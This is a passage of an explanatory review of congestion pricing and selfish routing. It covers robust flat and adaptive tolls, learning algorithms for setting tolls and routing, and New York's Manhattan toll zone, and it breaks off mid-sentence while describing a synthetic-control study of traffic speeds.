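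A flat toll set before anyone knows the day's demand and capacity still earns, on average, at least half as much as a dynamic toll that adapts to them. The expected social cost under this flat toll is also still at most twice the minimum if the condition on the train holds every day.

The paper's second model covers a whole city centre, where traffic flows freely up to a critical number of vehicles. Beyond that number, queues block junctions and fewer cars get through per hour. If the extra cost of public transport is low enough, a flat toll equal to that cost keeps the city at its highest throughput, and the two-thirds and factor-of-two guarantees both hold. Otherwise, a flat toll can let congestion reduce capacity, and its revenue can fall below half of the maximum.

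Jalota and colleagues fitted the first model to the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge and the second to New York's toll zone, for weekday mornings from 5 to 10. The results depend on how much worse people find a minute on public transport than a minute of driving. Earlier studies suggest it is 1.5 to 5 times as bad. Within that range, flat tolls on the Bay Bridge earn at most 10 percent less than the best dynamic toll, and social cost is at most 25 percent above the minimum. In New York, revenue is at most 20 percent lower and social cost at most 8 percent higher. Over most of this range, the flat toll that maximises revenue is also the one that minimises social cost.

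The tolls in force, $8.50 on the bridge and $9 in New York, match the model's best flat tolls if public transport is about 1.8 times as bad as driving. At that value, flat tolls earn about 97 percent of the maximum revenue, and social cost is less than 1 percent above the minimum. The researchers looked for the value that produces this match, so it does not show that either city has chosen the right toll. The New York model also leaves out roads outside the zone (the section on cities reports what researchers measured there).

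Measuring results as percentages of social cost also overstates how well flat tolls reduce delay, because social cost includes parking and the time a trip takes on an empty road. In the example with the train, if driving on an empty road costs $20, the flat toll of $6 brings social cost to within 4 percent of the minimum but leaves 31 percent of the avoidable cost.

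## What can a toll-setter guarantee without knowing demand or users?

A road authority usually has to announce its tolls before it knows how many people will travel, which roads will be closed or how strongly drivers will react to a charge. Brown and Marden, in *Studies on Robust Social Influence Mechanisms*, define two standards for such tolls. Tolls are strongly robust to a wrong guess about demand, for example, if traffic reaches the system optimum at any level of demand. They are weakly robust if total latency is never higher than it would be without tolls. Charging nothing automatically meets the weaker standard, so the difficulty is to meet it while also reducing congestion.

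The table lists what the authority has to know to set the main kinds of toll in this section.

| Toll | Layout | Demand | Latency functions | Toll sensitivities | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, for one level of demand | Yes | Yes | All links | Yes | Optimum |
| Marginal-cost, varying with traffic | No | No | That link only | Yes, one value for all users | Optimum |
| Very large, varying with traffic | No | No | That link only | No, but all above some minimum | As close to the optimum as desired |
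| Capped, varying with traffic | Parallel links only | Upper limit | That link, and limits for the rest | Lowest and highest | Limited price of anarchy |
| Fixed, for all levels of demand | Only to avoid subsidies | No | Empty travel times and a shared power | Yes, one value for all users | Optimum |

### Fixed tolls

The constant toll of 1/2 on Pigou's narrow road stops being optimal when roadworks slow the wide road, so it is not strongly robust to changes in latency. But the toll never increases total latency on this network. For example, if the wide road becomes faster and takes only 3/4, total latency is 0.625 with the toll, 0.75 without it and 0.609 at the optimum.

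A fixed toll can do harm in Braess's network. Brown and Marden put a toll of 1 on the connecting link, which produces the optimal flow when demand is one unit. When demand is a quarter of a unit, the optimal flow sends everyone across the link, and each trip takes 1/2. Users would choose this route without a toll, but the toll moves them to the two routes that avoid the link, where each trip takes 9/8. The toll raises total latency whenever demand is below 2/3, and the ratio of total latency to the optimum grows without limit as demand approaches zero.

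An authority might prefer a general rule that sets a fixed toll on each link from that link's latency function alone. Brown and Marden prove that the only such rule that never raises total latency is to charge nothing, even if all users have the same known sensitivity. Suppose a link with latency 2x runs parallel to two links in a row, each with latency x. Traffic splits evenly without tolls, which is already optimal, so the toll on the 2x link must equal the sum of the other two tolls. Now put a 2x link beside a single link with latency x. Traffic again splits optimally without tolls, so the two tolls must be equal. The toll on a 2x link must therefore be both equal to and twice the toll on an x link, which is possible only if both tolls are zero.

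The same argument works for any power of x. For a link with any other latency function, Brown and Marden place a link of this toll-free kind beside it, steep enough that moving traffic onto it would raise total latency. Any positive toll on the original link would move traffic this way and so raise total latency.

### Marginal-cost tolls and misjudged users

Marginal-cost tolls that vary with traffic are strongly robust to changes in network layout and demand, but not to a wrong guess about users' sensitivity to tolls. If the authority assumes a sensitivity of 1 but all users in Pigou's network have sensitivity α, a share 1/(1 + α) of them takes the narrow road. Total latency is then 0.78 if α is 1/2 or 2, and 0.92 if α is 1/10 or 10, compared with 0.75 at the optimum and 1 without tolls.

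When users differ, the tolls can make traffic worse. One of Brown and Marden's examples amounts to Pigou's network with an extra half unit of users, who can take either the narrow road or a detour of their own that takes 3/2. At the optimum, only the extra users take the narrow road, and total latency is 1.25. Without tolls, half of the original users join them. The narrow road then carries 1 unit and takes as long as the wide one, and total latency is 1.5.

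Now suppose the newcomers have a sensitivity of 1 and the original users ignore tolls. On the narrow road, a newcomer would face a travel time of 1 and a toll of 1, so all newcomers take the detour. The original users fill the space the newcomers leave, the narrow road stays as slow as before, and total latency rises to 1.75. Similar harm can occur if the original users have a low but positive sensitivity.

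*Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?* (Brown and Marden, 2019) considers all rules that set the toll on a link from that link's own latency function and traffic. It proves that if users differ in their sensitivity to tolls and some may be almost indifferent to them, every such rule that lowers the worst-case price of anarchy raises total latency on some network.

The proof starts with simple networks in which traffic is already optimal without tolls, so a harmless rule must leave it alone. Only tolls of the form

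κ₁ · ℓ(x) + κ₂ · x · ℓ′(x)

pass these tests, with the same κ₁ and κ₂ on every link. If κ₂ is zero, the toll is proportional to travel time and changes nobody's route. If κ₂ is positive, Brown and Marden construct a network on which the toll does harm.

Ordinary marginal-cost tolls can increase total latency when users differ in their sensitivity to tolls. An example is Braess's network with a latency of 9/8 instead of 1 on the two constant-latency links, plus a bypass from s to t with a latency of 3. One unit of users has a sensitivity of 1 and another unit has a sensitivity of 1/8. Without tolls, nobody takes the bypass and total latency is 4.5. With tolls, all the more sensitive users take the bypass, all the others take the connecting link, and total latency is 5.

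Parallel roads are an exception, because marginal-cost tolls never raise total latency there if the authority scales them to the most sensitive users. If sensitivities range from 1 to 10, it charges a tenth of x · ℓ′(x), so that even the most sensitive users do not overreact. Tolls this low reduce the worst-case price of anarchy only from 1.33 to 1.25 for linear latency functions, and from 2.15 to 1.71 for polynomials of degree 4. A toll of 0.9 · ℓ(x) + x · ℓ′(x) also never raises total latency on parallel roads and lowers the two figures to 1.06 and 1.11, but users pay much more.

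### Very large tolls

Raising tolls further can make up for not knowing the users on any network. Brown and Marden, in *Optimal Mechanisms for Robust Coordination in Congestion Games*, propose charging a multiple κ of each link's marginal cost:

κ · (ℓ(x) + x · ℓ′(x))

As κ grows, travel time becomes negligible compared with the toll. All users then look for the route with the lowest marginal cost, whatever their sensitivity, and the resulting flow is optimal. On any given network, the authority can therefore bring total latency as close to the optimum as it likes, as long as every user's sensitivity is above some positive minimum. The impossibility result assumes no such minimum, so for any given toll there can be users who hardly notice it.

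In Pigou's network, the toll is 2κx on the narrow road and κ on the wide one. In an earlier version of the paper, Brown and Marden work through this case for sensitivities between 1 and 10. With κ = 1, between 52 and 67 percent of users take the narrow road, and the price of anarchy is at most 1.04. With κ = 10, that share is between 50 and 52 percent, and the price of anarchy is below 1.001.

With κ = 10, the toll on each road is at least 10 for a trip that takes at most 1 unit of time. Only the difference between the two tolls affects route choice, and it is less than 1/2. An authority that knew the layout could subtract 10 from both tolls without changing anyone's route, but without that knowledge it cannot tell how much is safe to subtract. Brown and Marden note that very large tolls might also make people stay at home, an option their model does not include.

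The proof does not show how large κ has to be on a particular network. If all users have the same unknown sensitivity of at least S, the price of anarchy is at most 1 + 1/(κS) on every network, so κS = 10 keeps the loss within 10 percent. For users with different sensitivities, Brown and Marden simulated 2,314 routing problems, created by randomly deleting links from a 13-link network and varying the latency functions, demand and sensitivities. With κ = 1/2, the price of anarchy was below 1.01 in three-quarters of the cases. These results are encouraging, but they come from variants of one small network.

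### Tolls with a cap

If the law or public opinion limits tolls, the authority can no longer guarantee the optimum. Brown and Marden calculate the best it can do on parallel roads with latency ax + b. The best toll has the form κ₁ax + κ₂b. If L is the lowest sensitivity and H the highest, then

κ₂ = (κ₁²LH − 1)/(L + H + 2κ₁LH)

or zero where this formula is negative. The authority raises κ₁ until the toll on the road with the largest possible a and b reaches the cap. With k = κ₁L and q = L/H, the price of anarchy is then at most

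4/3 · (1 − (1 + k)(q + k)/(1 + 2k + q)²)

or 4/3 · (1 − k/(1 + k)²) if the cap is so low that κ₂ is zero. The table applies these formulas to one unit of traffic with sensitivities from 1 to 10, on roads where a and b are at most 1.

| Cap on tolls | Best toll | Highest price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 1.333 |
| 0.1 | 0.1ax | 1.223 |
| 0.32 | 0.32ax | 1.090 |
| 1 | 0.8ax + 0.2b | 1.037 |
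| 5 | 3.5ax + 1.5b | 1.004 |

With a cap of 1, users of Pigou's network pay 0.8x on the narrow road and 0.2 on the wide one. Two-thirds of users take the narrow road if everyone has a sensitivity of 1, which is too many, and only one-third take it if everyone has a sensitivity of 10, which is too few. Total latency is 7/9 in both cases, so the best toll balances the two errors. A multiple of marginal cost under the same cap leaves a price of anarchy of up to 1.12 in this network, because that toll has to work on every layout.

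The guarantee assumes that every road carries some traffic without tolls (Pigou's wide road is the limiting case). Otherwise, tolls could push toll-sensitive users onto a very slow road that nobody would normally use.

Fixed tolls do much worse under the same uncertainty, even if the authority knows everything except the sensitivities. In Pigou's network, the best fixed toll is 1/11. It leaves 10/11 of users on the narrow road if their sensitivity is 1, and only 1/11 of them if it is 10. The price of anarchy is 1.22 in both cases. A toll that varies with traffic can match that with a cap of 0.1. Brown and Marden prove that on any network of such parallel roads, no fixed toll has a better worst case than a varying toll of ax/H. Fixed tolls do better only when the authority knows the sensitivities fairly well and the cap on varying tolls is very low.

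### Fixed tolls that suit every level of demand

Fixed tolls do better when the authority knows the users but not how many of them will travel. Colini-Baldeschi, Klimm and Scarsini (2017), in *Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls*, assume that all users have the same known sensitivity. They prove that fixed payments can then produce the optimum at every level of demand, on any network, if all latency functions have the form

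ℓ(x) = t + a · xᵝ

with the same power β on every link. Here t is the travel time on the empty link, and a depends on its capacity. The BPR function has this form with β = 4.

The marginal cost of such a link is t + (β + 1) · a · xᵝ. If the authority pays users a subsidy of βt/(β + 1), they bear a cost of t/(β + 1) + a · xᵝ, which is the marginal cost divided by β + 1, so they route themselves optimally. For linear latency functions (β = 1), the subsidy is half the empty travel time. The subsidy doesn't depend on demand or a, so it stays optimal if demand changes or a road loses some of its capacity, as long as the road's empty travel time t and the power β stay the same.

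On parallel roads, the authority can replace the subsidies with tolls by adding the same amount to every road. On the two BPR roads that take 20 and 10 minutes when empty, the subsidies are 16 and 8 minutes. Adding 16 minutes to both leaves a toll of 8 minutes on the faster road. This is the same toll that produced the optimum for 7,000 travellers, and it also produces the optimum for any other number.

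In Braess's network, the toll on the connecting link has to be 1/2. (The paper's introduction gives it as 1, which contradicts the paper's own theorem.) With one unit of traffic, any higher toll also works, but only 1/2 still lets users cross when demand is low and crossing is best.

In larger networks, the authority can assign a number to each junction and add to each link's payment the number at its end minus the number at its start. This changes the cost of every route between the same two places by the same amount, so nobody switches routes. If drivers can never return to a junction they have left, the authority can make the numbers increase enough along every link to turn all the subsidies into tolls.

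Around a loop, however, the additions cancel out. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues give an example with four junctions, two of them linked in both directions. The payments on these two links have to add up to a subsidy of 3/2, so at least one link must be subsidised. Some networks with loops have suitable tolls, but two-way streets are loops of this kind, so a city may have to subsidise some roads. If everyone has the same origin and destination, the authority can avoid an overall loss by charging every arrival a flat fee that covers the subsidies.

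The shared power is essential. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues prove that for any other smooth latency function that rises steadily and meets a mild convexity condition, there is a pair of parallel roads for which no fixed toll is optimal at every level of demand. Both roads have that latency function, but one takes a constant amount of time longer. A fixed toll can also fail when the roads have different powers. If one road has latency x and the other has latency 1 + y², the optimal toll on the first is 1/2 when the second is almost empty, 3/8 when total demand is about 1.4, and zero when it is 3. Since planners refit the BPR curve to local measurements, the powers may well differ within a real city.

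### Tolls based on the shape of the network

Paul, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Aware Congestion Pricing*, look for a simpler correction that makes fixed tolls less dependent on demand. They compute the marginal-cost tolls at the optimum for a base level of demand and keep them fixed. They then add a fixed penalty on links that look like bottlenecks on the map. To find these links, they use a measure from geometry called Forman–Ricci curvature:

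F = 4 − (streets meeting at one end) − (streets meeting at the other end) + 3 · (triangles containing the link)

A street between two four-way junctions in a grid has F = −4, because many streets meet at its ends and no triangle offers a short detour. If it were part of two triangles, F would be 2. A link with negative F gets a penalty of λ · F² · ℓ′, where ℓ′ is the slope of the latency function at the traffic the link would carry if everyone took the route that is fastest on empty roads. F depends only on a link's immediate surroundings, so it can miss a bridge that is the only connection between two halves of a city.

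The researchers choose λ, the strength of the penalty, by simulating a 50 percent increase in demand on trips through the bottlenecks. They increase λ until traffic on the bottlenecks stops getting closer to the optimum or total latency rises by more than 1 percent. They then test the tolls on eight real road networks with 76 to 2,950 links, at up to three times the base demand.

In four of the networks (two districts of Berlin, Anaheim and Eastern Massachusetts), adding the penalty to the base tolls brings traffic on the bottlenecks 13 to 20 percent closer to the optimum when demand grows mainly on trips through them, and 22 to 29 percent closer when all demand grows equally. In Barcelona and Winnipeg the penalty makes little difference to the bottlenecks, and in Sioux Falls and Chicago the best penalty strength is zero.

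Paul and colleagues use curvature to define these bottlenecks, so the bottlenecks are partly a product of the method. When demand grows mainly at the bottlenecks, the links with the worst delays, chosen without regard to curvature, improve by 6 to 23 percent in the same four networks.

The penalty moves traffic away from certain links but hardly changes total latency. In the worst case for each network, the ratio of total latency to the optimum changes by between −0.12 and +0.22 percent. Paul and colleagues also prove that the penalty lowers an upper limit on the extra latency if it is similar enough to the change in the optimal tolls, but an authority could check this condition only once it knew the new demand.

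Penalties based on betweenness, the share of all shortest routes that pass through a link, give similar results to penalties based on curvature, with slightly lower total latency. Curvature is 8 to 347 times faster to compute, but this saves at most about two seconds, while computing the base tolls takes from half a second to two minutes.

The comparison leaves out the subsidies that Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues describe. If every link in a network has the usual BPR power of 4, a subsidy of four-fifths of each link's empty travel time would be exactly optimal at every level of demand in these tests. The penalty is therefore of most interest where powers differ or the authority cannot afford subsidies, and where the authority also cannot use the method in the next section, which updates tolls from measured traffic.

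## Can tolls and routing programs learn their way to the best routing?

A road authority that can measure travel times may not have to predict demand. The marginal-cost toll on a BPR road is four times the delay that congestion adds, and a similar rule holds for any latency function of the form t₀ + a · xᵝ:

x · ℓ′(x) = β · a · xᵝ = β · (ℓ(x) − t₀)

The authority therefore needs to know only the current travel time, the travel time t₀ on the empty road and the power β, not the road's capacity or the number of cars on it.

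### Delta-tolling

Sharon, Hanna and colleagues (2017), in *Real-time Adaptive Tolling Scheme for Optimized Social Welfare in Traffic Networks*, turn this formula into a scheme they call delta-tolling. After each measurement, the authority changes the toll on every link to

new toll = R · β · (current travel time − empty travel time) + (1 − R) · old toll

where R, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the toll responds.

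Pigou's network shows why R matters. If the narrow road has a toll of τ, its traffic settles at 1 − τ. If the authority starts without a toll and sets R = 1, the toll alternates between 1 and 0 and everyone keeps switching roads, as under Cole and colleagues' correction rule. With a lower R, each update multiplies the gap between the toll and its correct value of 1/2 by 1 − 2R. At R = 1/2 a single update closes the gap, and at R = 1/10 each update removes a fifth of it. Roads whose latency rises more steeply with traffic need a lower R. If the narrow road has latency x⁴, the factor is 1 − 5R, so with R = 1/2 the toll keeps overshooting its correct value. Traffic lights are another reason for a low R, because an unsmoothed toll would spike whenever a light turned red.

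*Network-Wide Adaptive Tolling for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Sharon, Levin and colleagues, 2017) proves that on BPR roads with constant demand, the flow is optimal once the tolls stop changing. It does not prove that the tolls always stop changing, but they did in simulations. The table shows average travel times in minutes for Sioux Falls and central Austin.

| Network | Traffic model | No tolls | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 4 | β = 8 |
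|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sioux Falls | BPR | 20.74 | 20.09 | 19.98 | 19.95 | 19.96 |
| Austin | BPR | 21.92 | 21.81 | 21.79 | 21.78 | 21.79 |
| Sioux Falls | Queues | 24.74 | 20.28 | 20.08 | 19.92 | 20.26 |
| Austin | Queues | 20.67 | 16.06 | 15.64 | 15.82 | 17.39 |

In the BPR model, traffic reaches a new equilibrium after every change in tolls. With β = 4, the tolls led to the system optimum after 11 rounds in Sioux Falls and 27 in Austin. Doubling or halving β made almost no difference.

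The second model limits how many cars fit on each stretch of road, so queues can spill back and block other roads. Drivers choose a new route at every junction. The best tolls found cut average travel time by 19 percent in Sioux Falls and 24 percent in Austin. (The first paper gives 24 and 32 percent because it divides the saving by the travel time with tolls.) The gains are larger than in the BPR model because tolls also prevent some of the blocking. Nobody has computed the optimum for this model, so it is unclear how much more time better tolls could save.

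The choice of R mattered more than the choice of β. Results were best at about R = 0.0001, while values near 1 made traffic worse than it was without tolls. At 0.0001, a toll takes about 7,000 updates to move halfway to a new level. If the tolls changed every few seconds, 7,000 updates would take longer than the simulated rush hour, and drivers would have paid only a fraction of the marginal-cost toll. This may be why Sharon and colleagues could offset a poor choice of one parameter by adjusting the other.

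They also simulated individual self-driving cars on a small grid. There, the best results required a β of at least 8, so the parameters need retuning when the traffic system changes. An earlier workshop paper, *Delta-tolling*, reported that tolls cut travel times by up to 35 percent in a similar simulator. In all these tests, every link could have a toll, and every driver knew the tolls and responded to them. In 2017 Sharon and colleagues considered a field test infeasible for technological and regulatory reasons. Tolls that respond to traffic do exist on single roads, such as the fast lane near Tel Aviv.

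A constant multiplier does not suit data networks. For a router queue with latency 1/(u − x), the marginal-cost toll is the added delay multiplied by u/(u − x), which is 2 at half capacity and 10 at 90 percent. This multiplier equals the current latency divided by the latency of the empty queue, so a router could still compute the toll from its own delay.

### Reaching a chosen flow by trial and error

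Delta-tolling relies on knowing the shape of the latency functions. *Achieving Target Equilibria in Network Routing Games without Knowing the Latency Functions* (Bhaskar, Ligett and colleagues, 2014) gives a method that needs little of this knowledge. In its model, the authority knows the map, the number of people travelling between each pair of places and the flow it wants. It posts tolls, observes where the traffic settles, and tries again.

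With two roads, the authority can easily find the right toll by trial and error. To get half of the traffic onto Pigou's narrow road, it raises the toll there if more than half of the users take that road and lowers it if fewer do. If each trial halves the range of possible tolls, seven trials shrink a range of 0 to 1 to a width of less than 0.01.

In a larger network, each toll affects traffic on many links, so the authority has to search for all the tolls together. Bhaskar and colleagues use the ellipsoid method, which extends this halving to many dimensions. The authority starts with a region of possible latency functions and tolls that is large enough to contain the true latency functions together with tolls that work. It takes the guess at the centre of the region and posts its tolls. If the traffic does not settle at the target, the guess is wrong in one of two ways:

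- The guessed tolls would miss the target even if the guessed latency functions were true. Some route in the target flow then costs more than an alternative according to the guess, which cannot happen under the correct latency functions and tolls.
- The guessed tolls would reach the target if the guessed latency functions were true. The observed traffic then uses some route that costs more than an alternative according to the guess, so the guessed latency functions are wrong.

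In both cases, the authority obtains an inequality that the truth satisfies and the guess does not. It discards every point that violates the inequality and repeats the search in the smaller region.

The search always finds tolls that work, if any exist, after a number of trials that is polynomial in the size of the problem. The authority may still never learn the true latency functions. If there is only one road, everyone takes it whatever the toll, so the authority can't infer its latency from the traffic. The tolls produce the target traffic exactly when latency functions are linear, and bring traffic on every link as close to the target as the authority likes when they are polynomial. For linear latency functions on networks built only by joining parts end to end or side by side, a faster method needs roughly as many trials as there are links, and no method can do much better. The authority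 can also exempt some links from tolls or limit what any user pays.

The authority still has to choose a target. Bhaskar and colleagues mention goals such as reducing traffic near hospitals and schools, which do not depend on latency functions. An authority that does not know the latency functions cannot compute the system optimum in advance, because the optimum depends on them.

### Learning the optimum itself

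*Learning Optimal Tax Design in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Cui, Fazel and Du, 2024) shows how an authority can approach the optimal routing without knowing it. In each round, the authority posts tolls that vary with traffic, waits for an equilibrium, and observes the traffic and travel time on every link. It can use two observations of a link at different traffic levels to calculate the average slope of travel time between them, and so estimate the link's marginal-cost toll.

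Obtaining these observations is the hard part, because the authority cannot directly set the amount of traffic on a link. The algorithm uses exploratory tolls to bring traffic to a point where a further small change gives new information about at least one link. It also makes every toll rise at least slightly with traffic, so that a small change in tolls cannot cause a large shift in traffic.

If total traffic and all latencies are at most 1, total latency comes within ε of the minimum after a number of rounds proportional to

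s · F²/ε

where F is the number of links and s limits how quickly the slope of a latency function can change. The number of possible routes does not matter. For the 76 links of Sioux Falls, with s = 1 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 580,000 rounds, before multiplying by an unknown constant. At one round a day, that is almost 1,600 years. This is an upper bound for the worst case, and real networks may need far fewer rounds. Still, delta-tolling needed only 11 rounds in Sioux Falls because it started from the right form of latency function, which suggests that even rough knowledge of the shape is valuable.

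A simpler approach is to change tolls in whichever direction lowers total latency, but this can get stuck. If the toll on Pigou's narrow road is above 1, nobody uses the road, and a small change in the toll does not affect total latency. The toll therefore stays where it is, even though total latency is at its maximum of 1. Delta-tolling avoids this because an empty road has no delay, so its toll falls.

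Gradient methods can nevertheless work well in simulations. *End-to-end differentiable network traffic simulation with dynamic route choice* (2026) uses a traffic simulator that also calculates how a small change in each toll would affect total travel time. After 10,000 rounds of toll adjustments, total travel time had fallen 54.5 percent, from 1.12 million to 0.51 million vehicle-hours. Most of the tolls were in or around the congested city centre. An authority could not realistically run 10,000 trials on real roads, so it could use such tolls only if the simulator predicted drivers' responses well.

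### When tolls and traffic adjust at similar speeds

Bhaskar et al. and Cui et al. assume that traffic settles before the authority changes the tolls again. Suppose instead that each day in Pigou's network, traffic moves part of the way to the equilibrium for the current toll, and the toll moves part of the way to the marginal-cost toll for the current traffic.

If the toll and the routing programs both adjust fully every day, they repeat a four-day cycle. Each day, all traffic takes the same road, so total latency stays at 1, the same as without a toll. If both adjust halfway each day, the toll rises to 3/4 and traffic on the narrow road falls to 3/8 before both settle at 1/2. They reach 1/2 without oscillating around it only if one adjusts about six times as fast as the other.

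Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents*, therefore change tolls more slowly than users change routes. Their rule moves each toll part of the way to x · ℓ′(x), so the authority has to count traffic and know the slope of each latency function. They prove that the flow is optimal wherever tolls and traffic both stop changing. Users can adjust their routes by any rule that leads to an equilibrium when tolls are constant. For routing, however, they prove only that tolls reach the right level if the tolls start close enough to it. Earlier studies that they review let tolls and users adjust at the same speed, but covered narrower classes of games or required more of the authority, such as knowing how users adjust.

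*Dynamic Tolling for Inducing Socially Optimal Traffic Loads* (2021) showed that marginal-cost tolls that adjust to the traffic lead to the optimal load in the long run, even when travellers arrive and leave at random. In a simulation of Sioux Falls over 1,000 periods, *Online Learning for Traffic Routing under Unknown Preferences* (2022) found that tolls came close to their final level within a few periods and then kept oscillating. Larger adjustments got them there sooner but made them vary more afterwards.

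Drivers themselves may have to learn how long each route takes, and they might give up on a good road after one bad trip. *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments* (Fudenberg and He, 2026) studies travellers who learn only from their own trips. If average delays are linear in traffic and the authority charges fixed marginal-cost tolls, total travel time approaches the optimum as travellers become more patient and keep travelling for longer. Patient travellers will risk a slow trip today to find a better route. Without tolls, total travel time is at most 4/3 of the optimum, plus an error that shrinks to zero as travellers become more patient. These results require restrictions on travellers' initial beliefs, because with certain beliefs even a patient learner may stick with an inferior choice forever.

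Learners can also face high costs before they reach an equilibrium. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (2026) simulated passengers on the Amsterdam metro, without tolls. When all of them learned at the same rate, they eventually reached an equilibrium, but their costs were well above the equilibrium level in the meantime. After a new line opened, the disparity between passengers from two starting points kept oscillating.

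### Routers with a different objective

Drivers have their own aims, so an authority has to influence them with money. The operator of a data network can instead program its routers to pursue a different objective. Wolpert and Tumer (2002), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, propose to score each router by the difference it makes:

score = total cost − total cost if the router's own traffic were absent

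The router tries to keep this score low. The second term does not depend on how the router sends its traffic, so any choice that lowers the score lowers total cost by the same amount. A small amount of traffic on a link has a score per unit of ℓ(x) + x · ℓ′(x), which is the latency plus the marginal-cost toll, so the router takes the toll into account without anyone paying it.

Suppose ten routers each send a tenth of the traffic through Pigou's network. A router that minimises its own latency takes the narrow road unless the other nine are there, in which case both roads are equally fast. A router with a difference score instead minimises what it adds to total latency. The fifth router on the narrow road adds 0.09, less than the 0.10 it would add on the wide road. A sixth would add 0.11, so exactly five routers take the narrow road, which is the optimum. Because the score counts the whole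 effect of a router's traffic, it also works for large users, whom an ordinary marginal-cost toll would overcharge. In more complicated networks, though, the routers can still get stuck in a flow that they could improve only if several of them switched routes together.

Scoring every router by total cost would create the same incentives. But in a large network, one router's effect on the total is hard to detect among the effects of all the others. Subtracting what the total cost would be without that router's traffic removes much of this noise, so the router can learn faster which choices help.

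Wolpert and Tumer illustrate the problem with Braess's original network, in which the connecting link raises the cost for each of six travellers from 83 to 92. They then simulate lighter traffic on the same network. The table shows the average cost per packet.

| Traffic | Shortest paths, no connecting link | Shortest paths, with the link | Difference scores, with the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.50 | 31.00 | 31.00 |
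| 2 | 61.00 | 52.00 | 51.69 |
| 3 | 66.50 | 73.00 | 64.45 |
| 4 | 72.00 | 87.37 | 73.41 |

With difference scores, the routers use the new link when it helps and mostly avoid it when it does harm. In networks of 5 to 18 routers, Wolpert and Tumer report that the cost per packet was up to 32 percent higher with shortest-path routing than with their method, although one case in their results has a gap of 41 percent. Braess's paradox still occurred occasionally with difference scores, mainly in heavy traffic, but the increase in cost was smaller.

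Each kind of router had an advantage in the comparison. The shortest-path routers knew the recent load on every router, while the learning routers had to estimate the effects of their choices from similar past situations. But the main experiments used a "steering" setting of 0.5, which let a version of the algorithm with full knowledge of the network make some of the decisions. Without this help, the learning routers did about as well as shortest paths on Braess's network and worse on the largest one. The results therefore support the choice of objective more than they show that simple routers can learn to pursue it unaided.

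### Programs that compute their own tolls

Ramos, da Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Toll-based reinforcement learning for efficient equilibria in route choice*, combine marginal-cost tolls with programs that learn by trial and error. In their method, TQ-learning, a program for each driver keeps an estimate of what every available route costs. It usually picks the cheapest route but sometimes tries one at random. After the trip, it computes

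cost = travel time + β · (travel time − empty travel time)

and moves its estimate for that route part of the way towards this figure. The second term is the same toll as in delta-tolling. If β is the same on all links, the program needs only the travel time of its own trip and the time the trip would take on empty roads. Computing exact difference scores would require information about the whole network.

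The program computes the toll after the trip, so drivers pay for the traffic that was actually there. Ramos and colleagues give an example with ten drivers, of whom 6 take the narrow road in the first round, 10 in the second and 5 in the third. The toll should equal the number of cars on that road. If the authority bases it on the previous round, drivers on the road pay 6 each instead of 10 in the second round, and 10 each instead of 5 in the third. However, when tolls are charged afterwards, drivers do not know the price when they choose a route and have to learn what to expect.

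Ramos and colleagues present a proof that TQ-learning converges to an equilibrium, which the tolls make the same as the system optimum. The proof has a gap, because it assumes that every program tries every route infinitely often, but the probability of a random choice shrinks by a constant factor each round. With the factor of 0.999 used in most of their experiments, a program makes only about 1,000 random choices on average, however long it runs. It could therefore stop exploring while its estimates are still wrong.

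The experiments are better evidence. With tolls, average travel time after 10,000 rounds was within 0.2 percent of the optimum when averaged over 15 networks. Without tolls, the same programs ended about 9.3 percent above the optimum. The researchers describe the difference as a 9.1 percent fall in congestion. But 11 of the 15 networks are variants of Braess's, which leave unusually large room for improvement. On the three networks based on real places (Anaheim, Eastern Massachusetts and Sioux Falls), tolls brought travel time only 0.7 to 2.3 percentage points closer to the optimum. On average, programs with exact difference scores did almost as well as TQ-learning.

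Ramos and colleagues acknowledge that slow learning is a practical obstacle. With one commute per working day, 10,000 rounds would take about 40 years, so the programs would have to learn in a simulator first or share what they learn. The method also assumes that all drivers value time equally.

Whether the toll has to be real money depends on who controls the programs. A network operator that owns its routers can give them any objective. But a car owner would gain by switching to a program that ignores a toll that isn't actually charged. In Pigou's network at the optimum, such a program would always take the narrow road, cutting its owner's travel time from 1 to 1/2 whenever the original program would have taken the wide road. If all owners switched, everyone would be back on the narrow road with a travel time of 1.

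## What happened in cities that introduced road tolls?

No city charges the full marginal cost on every link. New York, London and Stockholm charge for driving into or around the centre, and Singapore charges at gantries over busy roads. *For Whom the Bridge Tolls* explains that full pricing would require detailed data on each driver's route. Collecting this data with roadside sensors usually costs too much, and proposals to track cars by satellite often fail because of privacy concerns.

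Simpler tolls can still reduce delay if they make people drive less, travel at other times or choose other routes. Selfish routing theory is mostly about route choice, but most of the evidence from cities is about how much people drive. An experiment in Bangalore adds some evidence on when people travel and which routes they take.

### New York's toll zone

William Vickrey, the economist who developed the bottleneck model, first proposed charging drivers in Manhattan in the 1950s. Plans failed in 1977, 1987 and 2008 before New York State authorised the present scheme in 2019. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), the state agency that runs the city's subways and buses, approved a $15 charge. Governor Kathy Hochul paused the scheme in June 2024 and revived it that November at $9. Charging began on 5 January 2025.

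The zone covers Manhattan south of 60th Street, except for the highways along the two rivers. Car drivers pay $9 a day if they enter between 5 a.m. and 9 p.m. (9 a.m. to 9 p.m. at weekends), or $2.25 if they enter only at night. Drivers of large vehicles pay up to $21.60. Taxi passengers pay $0.75 per trip and ride-hailing passengers $1.50. Drivers on low incomes pay half price after ten trips in a month, and drivers who enter through certain tolled tunnels and bridges get a credit. The car charge is due to rise to $12 in 2028 and $15 in 2031.

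The $9 charge is very different from a marginal-cost toll. Someone who parks just south of 60th Street pays as much as someone who drives around the zone all day, and the charge is the same at 6 a.m. as at 4 p.m. Because it applies for 16 hours on weekdays, most commuters cannot avoid it by travelling a little earlier or later. The scheme therefore mainly tests whether people will give up car trips to the zone.

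### How much faster traffic became

Weekday speeds in the zone averaged 8.2 miles per hour in the four months before the toll and 9.7 in the two months after it. But traffic also sped up in the centres of other American cities that January. Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2026), in *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, therefore use Google Maps data to estimate how fast traffic would have moved without the toll. Their method, a generalised synthetic control, assumes that without a toll the logarithm of speed in city i at time t is

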